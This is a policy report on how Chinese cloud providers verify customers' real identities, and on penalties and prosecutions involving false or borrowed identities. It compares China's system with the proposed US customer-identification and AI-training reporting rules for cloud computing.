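A successful match is good evidence that the ID holder took part in the check, provided the software works. But the holder may have done so for a friend, an employer or money, and may never log in again. The police ministry calls the general problem *shiming bu shiren*, meaning that an account is registered under a real person's name but used by somebody else.

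### The network ID

On 15 July 2025 China introduced a national service that lets people prove their identity online without giving a website their name or ID number. The Ministry of Public Security, the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies issued the rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025). The service uses a "network number", which is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person but contains no readable personal details, and a "network certificate" that carries the number.

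Tsinghua University's *实名认证功能使用说明*, a guide for staff and students who want to link the network ID to their university account, shows how it works:

1. The user installs the state's app and holds an ID document against the phone, which reads the chip by near-field communication, the technology used for contactless payments. A relative's phone will do if the user's own cannot read chips.
2. On the university's website, the user scans a code with the app.
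3. The app checks the user's face, asking for movements such as blinking, turning the head or opening the mouth.
4. The website receives confirmation that the link has succeeded.

The app accepts seven kinds of document, including mainland ID cards, permits for residents of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and the permanent residence card for foreigners. It does not accept ordinary foreign passports.

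The service is legally voluntary. Article 33 of the Fraud Law supports its voluntary use but also lets companies use it to re-verify accounts suspected of fraud. The police ministry's network-security bureau reported 40 million enrolled people, 90 million app downloads and 280 million authentications in its one-year review, *筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (2026). That is roughly 3 per cent of China's population and about seven authentications per enrolled person, which suggests that people don't need the service to go online.

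The government is building its voluntary national online identity service into more of daily life. By July 2026, more than 530 apps and websites had connected to it, including WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state-owned banks. According to the ministry, eight laws, regulations or policy documents mentioned the service or encouraged organisations to prefer it in its first year, bringing the total to 25. 光明网's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026) reported that registration systems for civil-service examinations were also connecting to it. The service could remain officially voluntary while the alternatives become slower or disappear. Enrolment figures are where this would appear, but they do not show that it has happened.

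Critics mainly worry about surveillance. When the government published a draft in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, compared the scheme to fitting a monitor to everyone's online activity. Critics fear that a single state platform, run under the police, could track where each person logs in and block someone from many services at once. Under the older system, the police had to ask each company for its records.

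The government says the service protects privacy because companies no longer need to collect ID numbers, which they might leak or misuse. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), the rules bar a platform from also asking people who use the network ID for their readable details, unless a law requires it or the user agrees. A platform that has to verify someone but doesn't need to keep the ID information receives only the result. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua's AI institute, says in the same article that each authentication works only once, so a copied one is useless, and that a shopping site may not record the information.

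These replies address the risk of data theft from companies, as happened in South Korea, reasonably well, but they don't address the objection about the state. Zheng's assurance that nobody records the information applies to the shopping site, and he says the identity data is safe because it stays on the national platform. Both sides may be right, since the service can reduce what companies know about people while increasing what the state can know.

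A cloud provider that received only a "yes" from the network ID check would know less about its customer than it does now. The police could still find the person, but the provider could not, for example, compare the name with a sanctions list. Under Western proposals for compute, the provider would identify the customer itself, whereas with the network ID the state does this on the provider's behalf.

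Using the network ID to verify cloud customers is mostly hypothetical for now. The ministry's list of major internet platforms that use the service covers social media, shopping and travel but no cloud provider, and neither Huawei Cloud nor Alibaba Cloud includes the network ID among its ways to verify a customer. The ID is also only for natural persons, so it cannot verify a company.

Companies may soon have something similar. On 27 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration published rules on "distributed digital identity", *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定*, which it had issued with MIIT, the police ministry and eight other bodies. People, companies and even industrial equipment can obtain a digital identity recorded on a state-planned blockchain, and different platforms are supposed to recognise it. The police verify individuals, partly through the network ID, and the authority that manages company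 registration codes verifies companies. Foreign companies can use proof from a notary or law firm in their home country, among other documents. This identity is also voluntary. It would help a company prove that it is the one it claims to be, but the application procedure doesn't require the company to say who owns it.

### An individual signs up

Providers' instructions are the best evidence of how customers are checked today. They include practical details that no statute contains, such as which phone numbers the system rejects. But they don't show how often a false identity passes the checks, which would require test applications or records of accounts that turned out to be false.

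A student in Wuhan who wants to rent a server from Huawei Cloud first enters a mainland mobile number, types in the code she receives, sets a password and accepts the terms. She then has an account, but she cannot buy anything until she completes real-name verification. Huawei offers holders of mainland ID cards two ways to do this.

One is the face check. In the other, which uses a bank card, she enters her name, ID number, card number and the phone number her bank has on file, and all four must match. She also has to enter a code sent to that phone, according to Huawei Cloud's FAQ, *账号中心 常见问题* (2025). Both methods give an immediate result.

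The face check is therefore optional, and a customer who chooses the bank card never appears on camera for Huawei. The bank card check is still fairly demanding, because a thief with only a leaked name and ID number would also need the victim's card details and phone. But somebody who willingly lends an identity can provide all four items. They will match, because the bank and the phone company each checked that person against an ID card when they opened the account or the line.

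Alibaba Cloud relies on Alipay, the payment app from its affiliate Ant Group, to verify individual customers. Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* recommends that customers scan a code with Alipay and agree to share the identity information Alipay already holds, which saves them from typing in their name. The alternative is a face scan, also through Alipay. The recommended method is quicker, but it depends on Alipay's original identity check, which may have been done years earlier.

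The service can be paid for from a different Alipay account, which Alibaba tells customers may be their own, a family member's or a company's. The person verified and the person paying can therefore be different from the start, sometimes for innocent reasons, such as a parent paying for a student's server. The payment still leaves its own record.

Huawei does not verify anyone under 18, while Alibaba's minimum age is 14. One person's ID can verify three Huawei accounts. The limit for Alibaba accounts is six, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview*, and customers can ask either company for more. Alibaba offers individuals a narrower range of products than companies, while Huawei offers both the same range.

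### A company signs up

A company's business licence depends on an earlier identity check. In Beijing, the legal representative, shareholders, directors, supervisors and managers of a new domestic limited company must all verify their identities before submitting the application papers, according to the city's *实名认证指南*. They can do so with a bank card or through an app. Shanghai uses face recognition for people with the usual identity documents, and each verification is valid for 20 days, according to its guide *登记注册身份验证系统使用指南*. The licence carries a unified social credit code, which identifies the company in official records.

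Cloud providers rely mainly on that code and on the legal representative, the one person a Chinese company registers as entitled to act for it. The registry has also verified other people, including the shareholders, but providers do not ask for their details.

Huawei recommends verification by bank transfer. The customer enters the company's details and its bank account, and an employee scans a code with WeChat and verifies his or her own identity. A payment company then sends the account a random sum between RMB 0.01 and 0.99, and the customer has eight days to enter the amount on Huawei's website. This shows that the customer can see the company's bank account or knows somebody who can. The legal representative does not have to take part or even know about the verification.

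Huawei allows three wrong entries before the customer has to start again. If all 99 possible amounts are equally likely, someone guessing the sum would succeed within three tries about 3 per cent of the time. Huawei allows six failed verifications by this method, so someone who used them all would have about a 17 per cent chance overall. The employee's own identity check is a deterrent, because an impostor would have to give their own name or use somebody else's.

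Another method uses the legal representative's phone number. The customer enters the company's name and the representative's name, ID number and phone number, and a third-party service checks that they match. The written instructions don't mention a face scan or a reply from the representative. The check doesn't work with numbers from virtual operators, which resell other companies' network capacity, or with numbers that have been moved from one phone company to another or registered in a relative's name. These exclusions show that the check does more than test the number's format.

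Huawei also lets companies upload their business licence. The legal representative then scans their face, or an authorised employee does so and supplies a letter stamped with the company's physical seal, since Huawei does not accept electronic ones. Huawei rejects companies whose licences have expired or been revoked, and advises newly registered companies to wait seven working days before applying.

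Alibaba Cloud has four methods, and two of them do not involve the legal representative.

| Method | Does the legal representative take part? | Licence photo needed? | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, bank transfer | No; an employee completes it | No | 30 minutes to 3 working days |
| Huawei, representative's phone | Details must match; no action in the written steps | No | Immediate |
| Huawei, company documents | Yes, or an authorised employee with a sealed letter | Yes | Immediate to 3 working days |
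| Alibaba, face scan | Yes, through Alipay | No | A few minutes |
| Alibaba, bank transfer | No; any employee can complete it | Yes | 1 to 7 working days |
| Alibaba, representative's Alipay account | Yes | Yes | 1 to 3 working days |
| Alibaba, company's Alipay account | No | Yes | 1 to 3 working days |

A customer needs only one of these methods, so someone trying to cheat would choose the easiest. The face scan would be a serious obstacle for someone with stolen company papers, and the bank transfer probably would be too. None of the seven methods is much of a problem for someone who owns a shell company or has persuaded its legal representative to cooperate, because the company exists, its bank account works and its legal representative can pass the face scan.

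Amazon Web Services has two regions in mainland China, run by the Chinese companies Sinnet and NWCD. It opens accounts there only for mainland legal entities, so the student in Wuhan could not register. A company uploads its registration certificate and names an information-security officer, who must provide an ID document and be able to deal with regulators in Chinese. The contact's name must match the ID, and the sign-up instructions also require a mainland mobile number. The published steps include neither a face scan nor a bank transfer. The authorities do get a named person to call when a customer's website causes trouble, and neither Huawei nor Alibaba lists such a contact as part of verification.

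### When the check applies, and to which foreigners

On the Chinese sites of Huawei and Alibaba, customers must verify their identity before they buy or use cloud resources. SiliconFlow, a Chinese platform for running AI models, lists only two restrictions on unverified users in its instructions: they cannot add money to their accounts or request invoices. The same instructions cite the legal ban on serving unidentified customers, but if the platform gives new users free credit, they might be able to run models before verifying their identity. The amount of computing would presumably be small.

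Alibaba and Huawei also run international sites, where the rule depends on the location of the servers. Alibaba's international customers register with an email address and a phone number from outside the mainland. They have to verify their identity for purposes such as using mainland resources or applying for credit, according to Alibaba Cloud's comparison of its two sites. Alibaba Cloud's *Account Center* also lists signing online contracts. Huawei's international site requires verification only for mainland resources.

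A customer of Alibaba's Chinese site must pass Chinese real-name verification before renting a server in Singapore, because the site requires it before any purchase. A customer of the international site can rent a server there without it, as long as nothing else triggers the requirement. The law's territorial limit probably explains why the international site doesn't always require verification. Alibaba's practice on the Chinese site goes further than the law seems to require.

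Foreigners who want mainland servers can verify their identity, but the process relies more on images of documents. On Alibaba's international site, an individual uploads a passport or driving licence, which must be issued by the country or region given for the account. A company submits its registration number, its address and images of its certificate. Companies that plan to buy mainland resources also go through a separate compliance review. An older Alibaba page recommends Hong Kong for customers who want to reach mainland users but cannot complete verification.

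Individuals can verify their identity on Huawei's Chinese site with a foreign passport. They upload a photograph of themselves holding the passport, and staff take up to three working days to review it. Signing up still requires a mainland phone number, and Huawei's guide also directs people who are not mainland residents to its international site. Foreign companies can use documents from their home country to buy mainland servers through the international site. To offer the public an online service from those servers, however, they need a branch or representative office registered in mainland China. This is because sites hosted on the mainland require a separate registration, called website filing.

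Foreign documents are harder to check than Chinese ones. The Chinese police hold no record of an Indian driving licence or a company in Delaware, so the provider has to judge whether the image of the document looks authentic or pay someone to check abroad. SiliconFlow avoids the problem by asking holders of ordinary foreign passports to contact its staff instead of verifying them online.

### A check that providers seldom repeat

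The Cybersecurity Law requires customers to provide identity information when they sign up, and providers' procedures similarly rely on details that were valid at the time of the check. Huawei tells company customers that if their business licence expires after verification, neither the verification nor the service is affected. Individuals can also close the bank card they used for verification, or change the phone number linked to it, without affecting either. A company does not have to tell Huawei when it replaces the employee it authorised to complete the check.

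When a company's main Huawei account creates a sub-account, the sub-account inherits the main account's verified identity. Existing accounts must be verified before they can join. Employees can have their own logins under an account, with separate passwords and permissions, but the verified identity belongs to the account.

Customers are expected to report a change of owner. At Huawei, transferring an account from one individual to another requires a form signed by both, proof of the old identity and a new verification. Alibaba Cloud's *Change a business entity or update a company name* requires an update when an account passes from one company to another, as shown by a change in the unified social credit code. The code stays the same if new investors buy the company itself, so such a sale does not count as a transfer between companies.

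The main exception is suspected fraud, for which the Fraud Law requires another check. A customer not suspected of fraud could verify an account once, by bank card, and rent servers for years without a facial check.

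## What penalties, prosecutions and research show about false and borrowed identities

The identity on a cloud account may be invented, stolen, or willingly lent by a real person. If it is lent, every record matches because the identity is real, even though someone else is using the account.

Enforcement records show that real-name checks have failed, including at a very large cloud company. But most of the records concern phone cards and bank accounts, so they are little help in estimating how many server accounts are registered under the wrong name.

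### Cases against cloud and server companies

In September 2017, three months after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, the communications regulator in Guangdong province found that Alibaba Cloud had given users network access without requiring their true identity. This breached Article 24 (now Article 26), according to *China's New Cybersecurity Law Brings Enforcement Crackdown* (2017), a review of early cases by the law firm Jones Day. Jones Day reports that the regulator ordered the company to correct the failure, but mentions no fine.

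The regulator was harsher with Shenzhen Sanren, an internet phone company that had also failed to ask for true identities. It fined Sanren RMB 50,000, the lowest fine the article allows, and told it to suspend business and close its website until it had fixed the problem. The law reserves fines for serious cases and for companies that refuse to correct themselves, so the regulator presumably considered Alibaba's breach less serious. Jones Day does not give the number of unidentified customers in either case.

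The Alibaba order is relevant to the old question of whether renting out servers counts as "network access". The Guangdong regulator evidently thought it did, five years before the Fraud Law named cloud services. But the customers concerned may all have been running websites, so the order is weaker evidence about customers who rent servers only for computing.

It is also unclear what Alibaba failed to do. Jones Day writes that the company did not *require* true identity information, while Xu (2017), in *Alibaba's cloud service receives correction order over failure to authenticate user identities*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, writes that it did not *verify* users' identities. Only Xu's account would show a regulator reading a duty to verify into an article that doesn't mention it.

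Penalties were usually light at the time. Norton Rose Fulbright (2017), another law firm, counted 15 publicised cases under the new law by 16 October 2017. About two-thirds ended mainly in warnings or orders to correct, and the rest in fines of RMB 10,000 to 500,000. Most of the cases did not involve servers. One, for example, involved the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin, which had served users who had not given their true identity.

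In November 2021, MIIT ordered the cloud units of Alibaba and Baidu to do more against fraud. Caixin's *Alibaba, Baidu Ordered to Ramp Up Fraud Prevention* (2021) reports that the regulator had found a large number of scam websites on the two platforms. The order concerned the companies' network and information security duties, so it is not clear evidence that identity checks failed. The people behind the sites may have used borrowed identities or broken into other customers' servers, and some may have registered under their own names.

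In a 2026 case from Yancheng, a city in Jiangsu province, a local company rented out servers without verifying its customers' identities, according to a police ministry account republished in 贵州广播电视台's *公安部网安局公布2起拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务罪典型案例* (2026). The police penalised the company and gave it a deadline to fix the problem, which it missed. As a result, the ministry says, several people were defrauded and evidence in a criminal case was lost. A court gave the company's legal representative, a man surnamed Lu, a suspended sentence of eight months and a fine of RMB 10,000, or about $1,500.

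The charge was refusing to perform information-network security duties, under Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law. A provider commits this crime only if it neglects a legal duty, refuses a regulator's order to correct the failure, and serious harm follows. A company that fixes its identity checks after the first order is safe from this charge, even if it was careless before. Lu's conviction therefore shows that providers risk prosecution if they ignore the police, but it is weaker evidence that they risk it for poor identity checks alone.

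The ministry did not publish the size of the earlier penalty or the number of unverified customers. It said the company had failed to *verify* customers' identities, and it quoted Article 26 as part of the legal basis. The police now treat the article as a duty to check identities, whatever the Guangdong regulator meant in 2017.

Companies also face ordinary fines for identity failures, but the recent examples concern phones. In July 2025, MLex's *Beijing companies fined for anti-fraud, real-name registration violations* (2025) reported that Beijing's communications regulator had penalized six companies. Two had broken the registration rules for phone cards. The other four had breached the Fraud Law, for example by not registering phone users properly and not dealing with signs of fraud.

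| Company | Identity failure | Legal basis | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS Zhipin, recruitment site (August 2017) | Serving users who had not given their true identity | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 24 and 48 | Order to remove web pages |
| Alibaba Cloud (September 2017) | Not requiring true identity before giving network access | Cybersecurity Law, Article 24 | Order to correct |
| Shenzhen Sanren, internet phone service (September 2017) | Not requiring true identity | Cybersecurity Law, Article 24; phone registration rules | RMB 50,000; suspension of business and website |
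| Beijing Gome Electrical Appliance (reported July 2025) | Breach of phone card registration rules | Cybersecurity Law | RMB 200,000 |
| Beijing Bewinner Communications (reported July 2025) | Breach of phone card registration rules | Cybersecurity Law | RMB 50,000 |
| Four other Beijing companies (reported July 2025) | Failures that included registration of phone users | Fraud Law | RMB 50,000 to 1 million |
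| Server rental company in Yancheng (published September 2026) | Not verifying customers, then not correcting the failure | Cybersecurity Law, Article 26; Criminal Law, Article 286-1 | Administrative penalty; suspended prison sentence and RMB 10,000 fine for the legal representative |

### How many unidentified customers make a serious case

The Cybersecurity Law leaves a wide gap between its lowest and highest fines, and local police forces publish benchmarks to narrow it. The Beijing police's *违反〈中华人民共和国网络安全法〉处罚裁量基准*, which still uses the law's old article numbers, sets the fine partly by counting customers. For a company that provides access services, the bands are:

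- an order to correct and a warning for a breach that has done no harm and stays below the other bands;
- RMB 50,000 to 100,000 for 20 to 50 customers who have not given their true identity;
- RMB 100,000 to 500,000 for more than 50.

A company that disobeys a police order to correct the failure moves into the middle penalty band, even if nobody is harmed. It moves into the top band if the failure prevents police from obtaining evidence in a criminal case, which is close to what happened in Yancheng. For publishing and messaging services, the middle band starts at 100 users and the top band at 200. The Beijing police are evidently more concerned about anonymous access customers than about anonymous chat users.

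The benchmark calls the offence a failure to *verify* users' true identity, just as the ministry did in the Yancheng case.

The fine is capped at RMB 500,000 for violations involving more than 50 customers, a very small number for a large cloud company. If 10,000 customers are involved, the maximum comes to RMB 50 per customer. The benchmark also allows regulators to suspend the business or revoke its licence when 20 or more customers are involved. Internet cafés, where the policy began, face a stricter threshold and can be ordered to suspend business for failing to check the IDs of five customers.

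The benchmark counts customers regardless of what they rent, so an unidentified student with one small server counts the same as an unidentified company with a thousand AI chips.

### Why penalties are a poor guide to prevalence

The number of penalties depends on both how many breaches occur and what share of them inspectors find. If inspectors found 1 per cent of the 1,000 unidentified server customers in one province and 20 per cent of the 100 in another, the first province would record 10 cases and the second 20. Similarly, a rise in penalties from one year to the next may reflect more false identities or more inspections.

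The authorities then choose which cases to publicise. In September 2026, the police ministry reported 38,000 administrative cases from its 2026 campaign against organisations that neglected their duties to protect networks, data and personal information. 中国宁波网's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) reproduces the ten cases the ministry gave as examples. None involves a provider that failed to identify its customers. The rest may include many such cases, or the police may count them under another heading.

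In one of the ten cases, the police penalised a business for collecting too much identity data. An amusement park in Gansu province had lockers and entrance gates that opened only by facial recognition, and its violations included collecting visitors' facial data without sufficient need and without telling them. A cloud company that wanted to go beyond the registration rules, for instance by scanning every customer's face each month, would also have to consider these limits on collecting facial data.

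It is therefore hard to tell why so few penalties against large cloud companies have been published. The companies' checks may have improved since 2017. Inspectors may also miss borrowed identities that pass every check, because the provider's records look correct.

### People who lend, sell or steal an identity

Article 31 of the Fraud Law forbids people to illegally trade or lend phone cards, bank accounts, payment accounts or internet accounts, or to help others pass real-name verification illegally. It also forbids them to open any of these in someone else's name or by pretending to be someone's agent. A cloud account is presumably an "internet account", though the article does not name it.

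The Chongqing police's *违反〈中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法〉行为处罚裁量基准（修订）* (2025), in force since July 2025, turns the article into a scale. The main thresholds for trading, lending and helping with verification are as follows:

| Level | Phone cards or internet accounts | Bank or payment accounts | Times helping with verification | Fine if illegal income is below RMB 20,000 | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
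| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | Up to RMB 60,000 | None |
| More serious | 2–9 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Up to RMB 60,000 | 1–7 days |
| Serious | 10–14 | 4 | 5–9 | RMB 60,000–140,000 | 8–11 days |
| Especially serious | 15 or more | 5 or more | 10 or more | RMB 140,000–200,000 | 12–15 days |

When illegal income is RMB 20,000 or more, the fine is one to three times that income at the lowest level and seven to ten times at the highest. Lending even one account can reach the second level if a fraudster uses it to commit a crime, if the fraud operates from abroad, or if the lender works in the telecom, finance or internet industry.

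Impersonating someone or pretending to be an agent carries the same scale of penalties as lending cards or accounts, so in principle a person who lends their own identity faces the same punishment as one who takes another person's. The harm to the public may be similar, but lending gives an investigator a better lead, because the lender knows, or once knew, who received the account, whereas a victim of identity theft probably knows nothing about who took their identity.

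An individual can also face a harsher penalty than a company. Someone in Chongqing who lends one account risks a fine of up to RMB 60,000, while the Beijing benchmark prescribes a warning for a provider that has served one unidentified customer without causing harm. These penalties come from different cities and different laws, and a provider can face larger fines under the Fraud Law. Still, much of the deterrence is directed at the person who lends the name.

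The highest penalty levels include people who organise 40 or more others to trade or lend accounts. This threshold suggests that the police were prepared for organised dealing, not just students lending a login to a friend, but it doesn't show how many dealers there are.

### Prosecutions for assisting online crime

More serious cases go to court, often on charges of assisting online criminal activity. Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law, quoted in 新华网's *公安部网安局公布帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪5起典型案例* (2026), covers anyone who knows that others are committing crimes online and gives them technical support, such as internet access, server hosting or network storage, or helps them with advertising or payments. In serious circumstances the maximum sentence is three years in prison.

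The word "knows" is important in borrowed-identity cases because this charge depends on what the person understood. A man who rents a server for a fraud gang, knowing its purpose, can go to prison. If he lends an account to a cousin without asking questions, he has a defence to this charge but may still be fined under the Fraud Law.

The police ministry published five cases of aiding online crime on 6 December 2026, according to 法治网's *公安部网安局公布5起打击帮信罪典型案例* (2026). In the only case involving rented servers, the police say a suspect surnamed Yao, in Tianjin, rented them and used them to provide technical services to a fraud gang abroad. The investigation continues, and the police have not said what kind of servers these were or whose name was on the account.

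Three of the other cases were about scam calls or text messages. One of these, in Hunan province, has led to the only conviction among the five. A man surnamed Han received one year and two months in prison and a fine of RMB 2,000 for setting up equipment that let a gang abroad call its victims remotely. In the remaining case, from Guangdong, the police accuse several people of providing a gang abroad with real-name verification for online payment accounts. If the accusation is true, they were supplying a service that the registration rules are meant to prevent.

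Five cases picked for publicity cannot show what share of such crime involves servers, and neither can the national totals. In the first half of 2026, prosecutors charged 77,000 people with crimes committed through networks and 32,000 with telecom and online fraud, according to 钛媒体's *最高检：今年上半年检察机关起诉利用网络实施犯罪7.7万人* (2026). They charged 2,641 with offences involving personal data. None of these figures separates people who traded accounts from other defendants, or cloud accounts from bank cards.

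The last figure is also a bad measure of how many identities are in circulation, because one seller can have thousands. For fraud-related sales of ordinary personal data, the Chongqing scale starts its second level at 500 records and its highest at 4,000, and police can punish these cases without a trial.

Phones and bank cards dominate the record because of the scale of telecom and online fraud. China's police solved 258,000 such cases in 2025, and the authorities blocked 3.6 billion scam calls and 3.3 billion texts, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026). A gang that telephones people and moves their money needs many phone numbers and bank accounts, but it may need only a few servers. The campaign against the trade in these numbers and accounts, known as "Card Breaking", began in 2020. The Ministry of Public Security's Draft Cybercrime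 Law would tighten the registration rules further.

### The right name and the wrong user

For AI compute, the most important cases may be those in which the identity was never false. The server account in Tianjin may have been in Yao's own name. If so, every detail that a provider checks was correct, and a face scan would have matched, even though the people who benefited from the servers were in another country.

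Someone can also use an account without its owner lending it. In one of the police ministry's ten examples from September 2026, an intruder placed a hidden administrator account on a cloud server belonging to a tourism company in Sichuan province. The intruder exported data in bulk from the company's ticketing system, and nobody noticed for a long time. The company was a real customer and, as far as anyone has said, its registration was genuine, so an investigator who looked up the server's registered user would find the victim.

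Another of the ten concerned a technology company in Qingdao. Criminals took control of its platform and used it to make scam calls. The company had not kept the network logs the law requires, so the police knew the platform operator's real name but lacked some of the records that might have led them to the intruders.

A provider would have to look at how the account is used to catch a willing lender or an intruder who arrives after sign-up. For example, it could check whether a dormant account suddenly starts using hundreds of chips. This method is limited because an account borrowed on its first day has no earlier pattern of use for comparison.

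People may be somewhat less likely to casually lend their identities for large rentals, because most would not risk having the bill for a thousand chips in their own name. This argument rests on incentives, however, and is weaker for a company set up to hold the account.

### What prices and measurements could add

Research on traded identities examines the market for them rather than police records. The underground dealers in Lee and Liu's study sold identities to microbloggers before China had a reliable way to verify identities online, so the study is poor evidence about cloud accounts today.

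If many sellers advertised verified cloud accounts at a steady price, that would suggest that the accounts are available and that identity checks impose a cost. If the price doubled after a provider introduced face scans, the scans would probably have made accounts harder to obtain. But advertised prices don't show whether buyers get working accounts. The seller may take the money and deliver nothing, or the provider may close the account the next day.

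Researchers also cannot work out the share of affected accounts from prices alone. If verified accounts sold for RMB 200 each, there could be a hundred buyers or a hundred thousand, and a low price can mean either that accounts are easy to supply or that few people want them. They would also need to know how many traded accounts were still in use and how many accounts the provider had in total.

A provider could get a better estimate by verifying a random sample of its customers again. If 20 out of 1,000 failed, it would estimate that 2 per cent of its accounts no longer matched their holders. This would still miss many borrowed identities, because someone who passed a face scan as a favour can usually be asked to do it again. To find those, the provider would have to investigate who was using the sampled accounts, which costs far more than repeating a scan.

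The penalties, prosecutions and official totals described above do not show how many cloud accounts are false or borrowed. For AI compute, even a percentage of accounts would not be enough, because an account can rent anything from a single server for a blog to a large part of a data centre.

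## How Western customer-identification rules for cloud computing compare

No Western government appears to require every cloud customer to register under a real name, as China does. The United States came closest in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it seems never to have finalized that rule. The American rule that did take effect, in November 2026, is narrower. It covers whether companies renting large amounts of AI compute, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China or another listed country.

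### An order about hackers

The 2024 proposal began with Executive Order 13984, a measure against hacking that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. According to *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021), the order built on a national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 and directed the Commerce Department to write identification and record-keeping rules for IaaS providers with foreign customers.

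The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes how foreign hackers rented American servers, used them to steal data or spy, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not have known who their customers were. The officials behind the order had much the same aim as the Chinese police, which was to find the person using a server.

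President Biden addressed AI later, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities. The proposal published on 29 January 2024 implemented both this order and the earlier one. It would therefore require providers to identify foreign customers of every size but report only the largest AI projects.

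### What a provider would have to learn

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain at least:

- the customer's full legal name, or every name under which a company does or has done business;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
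- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each visit.

A company would also state where it was incorporated and name its beneficial owners. The provider would have to verify these owners in the same way as the customer. The proposal uses the same definition of a beneficial owner as Egan and Heim.

The Department of Commerce left national ID numbers off the list because public comments had persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. China's system depends on the ID number because the police can confirm that it belongs to the name. An American provider has no database for checking the ID number of a customer in Jakarta or Lagos, so the number alone would add little. Huawei and Alibaba have the same difficulty with foreign passports.

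Each provider would write its own "Customer Identification Program", suited to its size, services and risks. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. This standard is looser than a match with a police record, but more explicit than the Chinese statutes, which require a true name without requiring cloud companies to check it.

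The proposal is less clear about timing. One paragraph requires verification before the account opens, but the next requires providers to set terms for using an account while verification continues, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The Department invited comments on whether to allow this early access. Chinese law has no comparable interim period.

The range of services covered is wide, including free trials, virtual private servers, dedicated servers, content-delivery networks and proxy services. Domain name registration is excluded because a registrar supplies no computing resources, although both Chinese statutes cover it.

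### Telling foreigners from Americans

Under the proposal, customers would not have to prove their identity if they and all their beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. The identification rules would still apply to an American company with even one beneficial owner who is not a U.S. person.

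A provider must identify Americans before it can exempt them, which is the basis of the main privacy objection. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that accurate checks on foreigners would probably force providers to collect and keep information about every customer, including Americans.

Under the proposal's preamble, providers would collect the basic information from all prospective customers, and the rule itself would require "reasonable due diligence" on anyone claiming to be American. In response to privacy concerns, the Department of Commerce proposed limits on access to the records and asked whether providers should securely delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. It also asked about privacy-protecting ways to verify identity.

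The objection is strong, because a hacker in another country can claim to live in Ohio. If the provider accepts the claim, the rule misses the people it was written for. If the provider checks such claims, Americans must provide evidence too. China avoids this dilemma by registering everybody, but this creates a much larger store of identity data.

### Repeat checks, resellers and annual figures

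Under the proposal, providers would have to check periodically after sign-up that customer information was still accurate, and customers would have to report new beneficial owners. The proposal sets no interval for these checks, so a provider could presumably choose a long one for low-risk customers. It still goes further than Chinese law, under which a cloud customer who arouses no suspicion of fraud may never be checked again.

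Providers would keep the identity records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The records would include a copy or description of each document, the results of other checks and an explanation of how the provider resolved any discrepancy. An investigator could then see the name on file and how well the provider had checked it.

Under the US proposal, American resellers would count as providers and have the same duties, though they could adopt the customer-identification program of the company whose services they resell. The proposal would regulate foreign resellers through their US suppliers, because the resellers are outside direct American control. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a compliant program, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew a reseller had not fixed a compliance failure. Foreign subsidiaries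 of American cloud companies would not count as US providers, a limit commenters had requested.

Each provider would certify to the U.S. Department of Commerce every year that its customer-identification program met the rule. The certification would include how many infrastructure-as-a-service customers the provider had, how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified, when it had opened each of those accounts, and what it planned to do about them. The provider would also have to track how often it had failed to verify someone.

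Nobody publishes counts of unverified customers for Chinese cloud companies. The American counts would still have been incomplete, because a provider can't count the customers who deceived it. Someone using a borrowed identity would have appeared in the certification as verified. Commerce could still have used the counts to see which companies left many accounts unverified and to choose which ones to inspect.

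### A way out for providers that watch for abuse

A provider could avoid most of these duties by running an approved "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". Under the program, the provider would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, restricting payment methods or closing the account. Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared its methods with others in the industry.

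The exemption rests on the idea that a provider may catch more hackers by monitoring account behavior than by collecting passports. That is plausible for stolen accounts, where the registered customer is the victim. The exemption is less helpful after an attack, when investigators want a name and an exempt provider may not have verified one. China's registration duty has no equivalent exemption, so a Chinese provider with excellent monitoring must still register every customer.

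The exemption would not have covered reports on AI training.

### Reports on large training runs

The AI part of the proposal would have required a report whenever a provider knew that a foreign customer was using, or could use, its service to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce:

- who the customer was, including its ultimate beneficial owner;
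- roughly how many computing operations the training would take;
- when it would start and finish;
- what model of AI chip it used;
- how the customer protected the finished model against theft, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years.

"Knowledge" here also includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when somebody deliberately avoids learning the facts. So a provider could not protect itself by declining to ask what a very large order was for.

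In one Department of Commerce example, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud. The American company must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. In another example, a model starts below the technical threshold, and the duty to report begins when changes during training show that the model will exceed it.

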